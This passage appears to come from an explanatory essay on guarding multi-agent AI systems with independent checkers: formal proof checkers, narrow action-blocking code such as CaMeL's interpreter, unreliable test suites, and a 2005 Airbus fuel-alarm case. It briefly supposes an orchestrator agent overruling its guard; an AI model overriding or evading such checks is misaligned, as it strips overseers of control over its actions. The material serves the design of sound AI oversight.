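A proof checker is probably the closest match. If agents write a program together with a formal proof that it meets a specification, the checker, a small, fixed piece of software, can verify each step of the proof, however unreliable the agents are. The remaining doubt is mostly about the specification. For example, a proof that a program always picks the city with the lowest ratio of fare to wage doesn't show that the fares are current.

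The guard could also be ordinary code that blocks a narrow class of actions, such as deleting anything outside one folder. Littlewood and Rushby note that software can generate such monitors automatically from a formally stated property. CaMeL's interpreter does a similar job for tool calls, but it has a known flaw, so by Littlewood and Rushby's standard it can't be claimed to be perfect. A guard can also block harmless actions. Littlewood and Rushby count the harm from these false alarms separately, since reducing one kind of failure can increase the other.

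A test suite is usually a poor candidate. It checks only some inputs, and its writers may forget the same cases as the programmers, so its failures can be correlated with theirs. Tests can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. A suite can still catch many mistakes, but its miss rate is a second failure rate, and the covariance between the suite's failures and the programmers' has to go back into the formula.

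A checker also needs the authority to act on what it finds. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. An agent team would have the same weakness if its orchestrator could overrule the guard.

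The approach works only for properties that someone can state precisely enough for simple software to check, so it cannot be used to judge, for example, a paragraph of advice about moving to Dublin.
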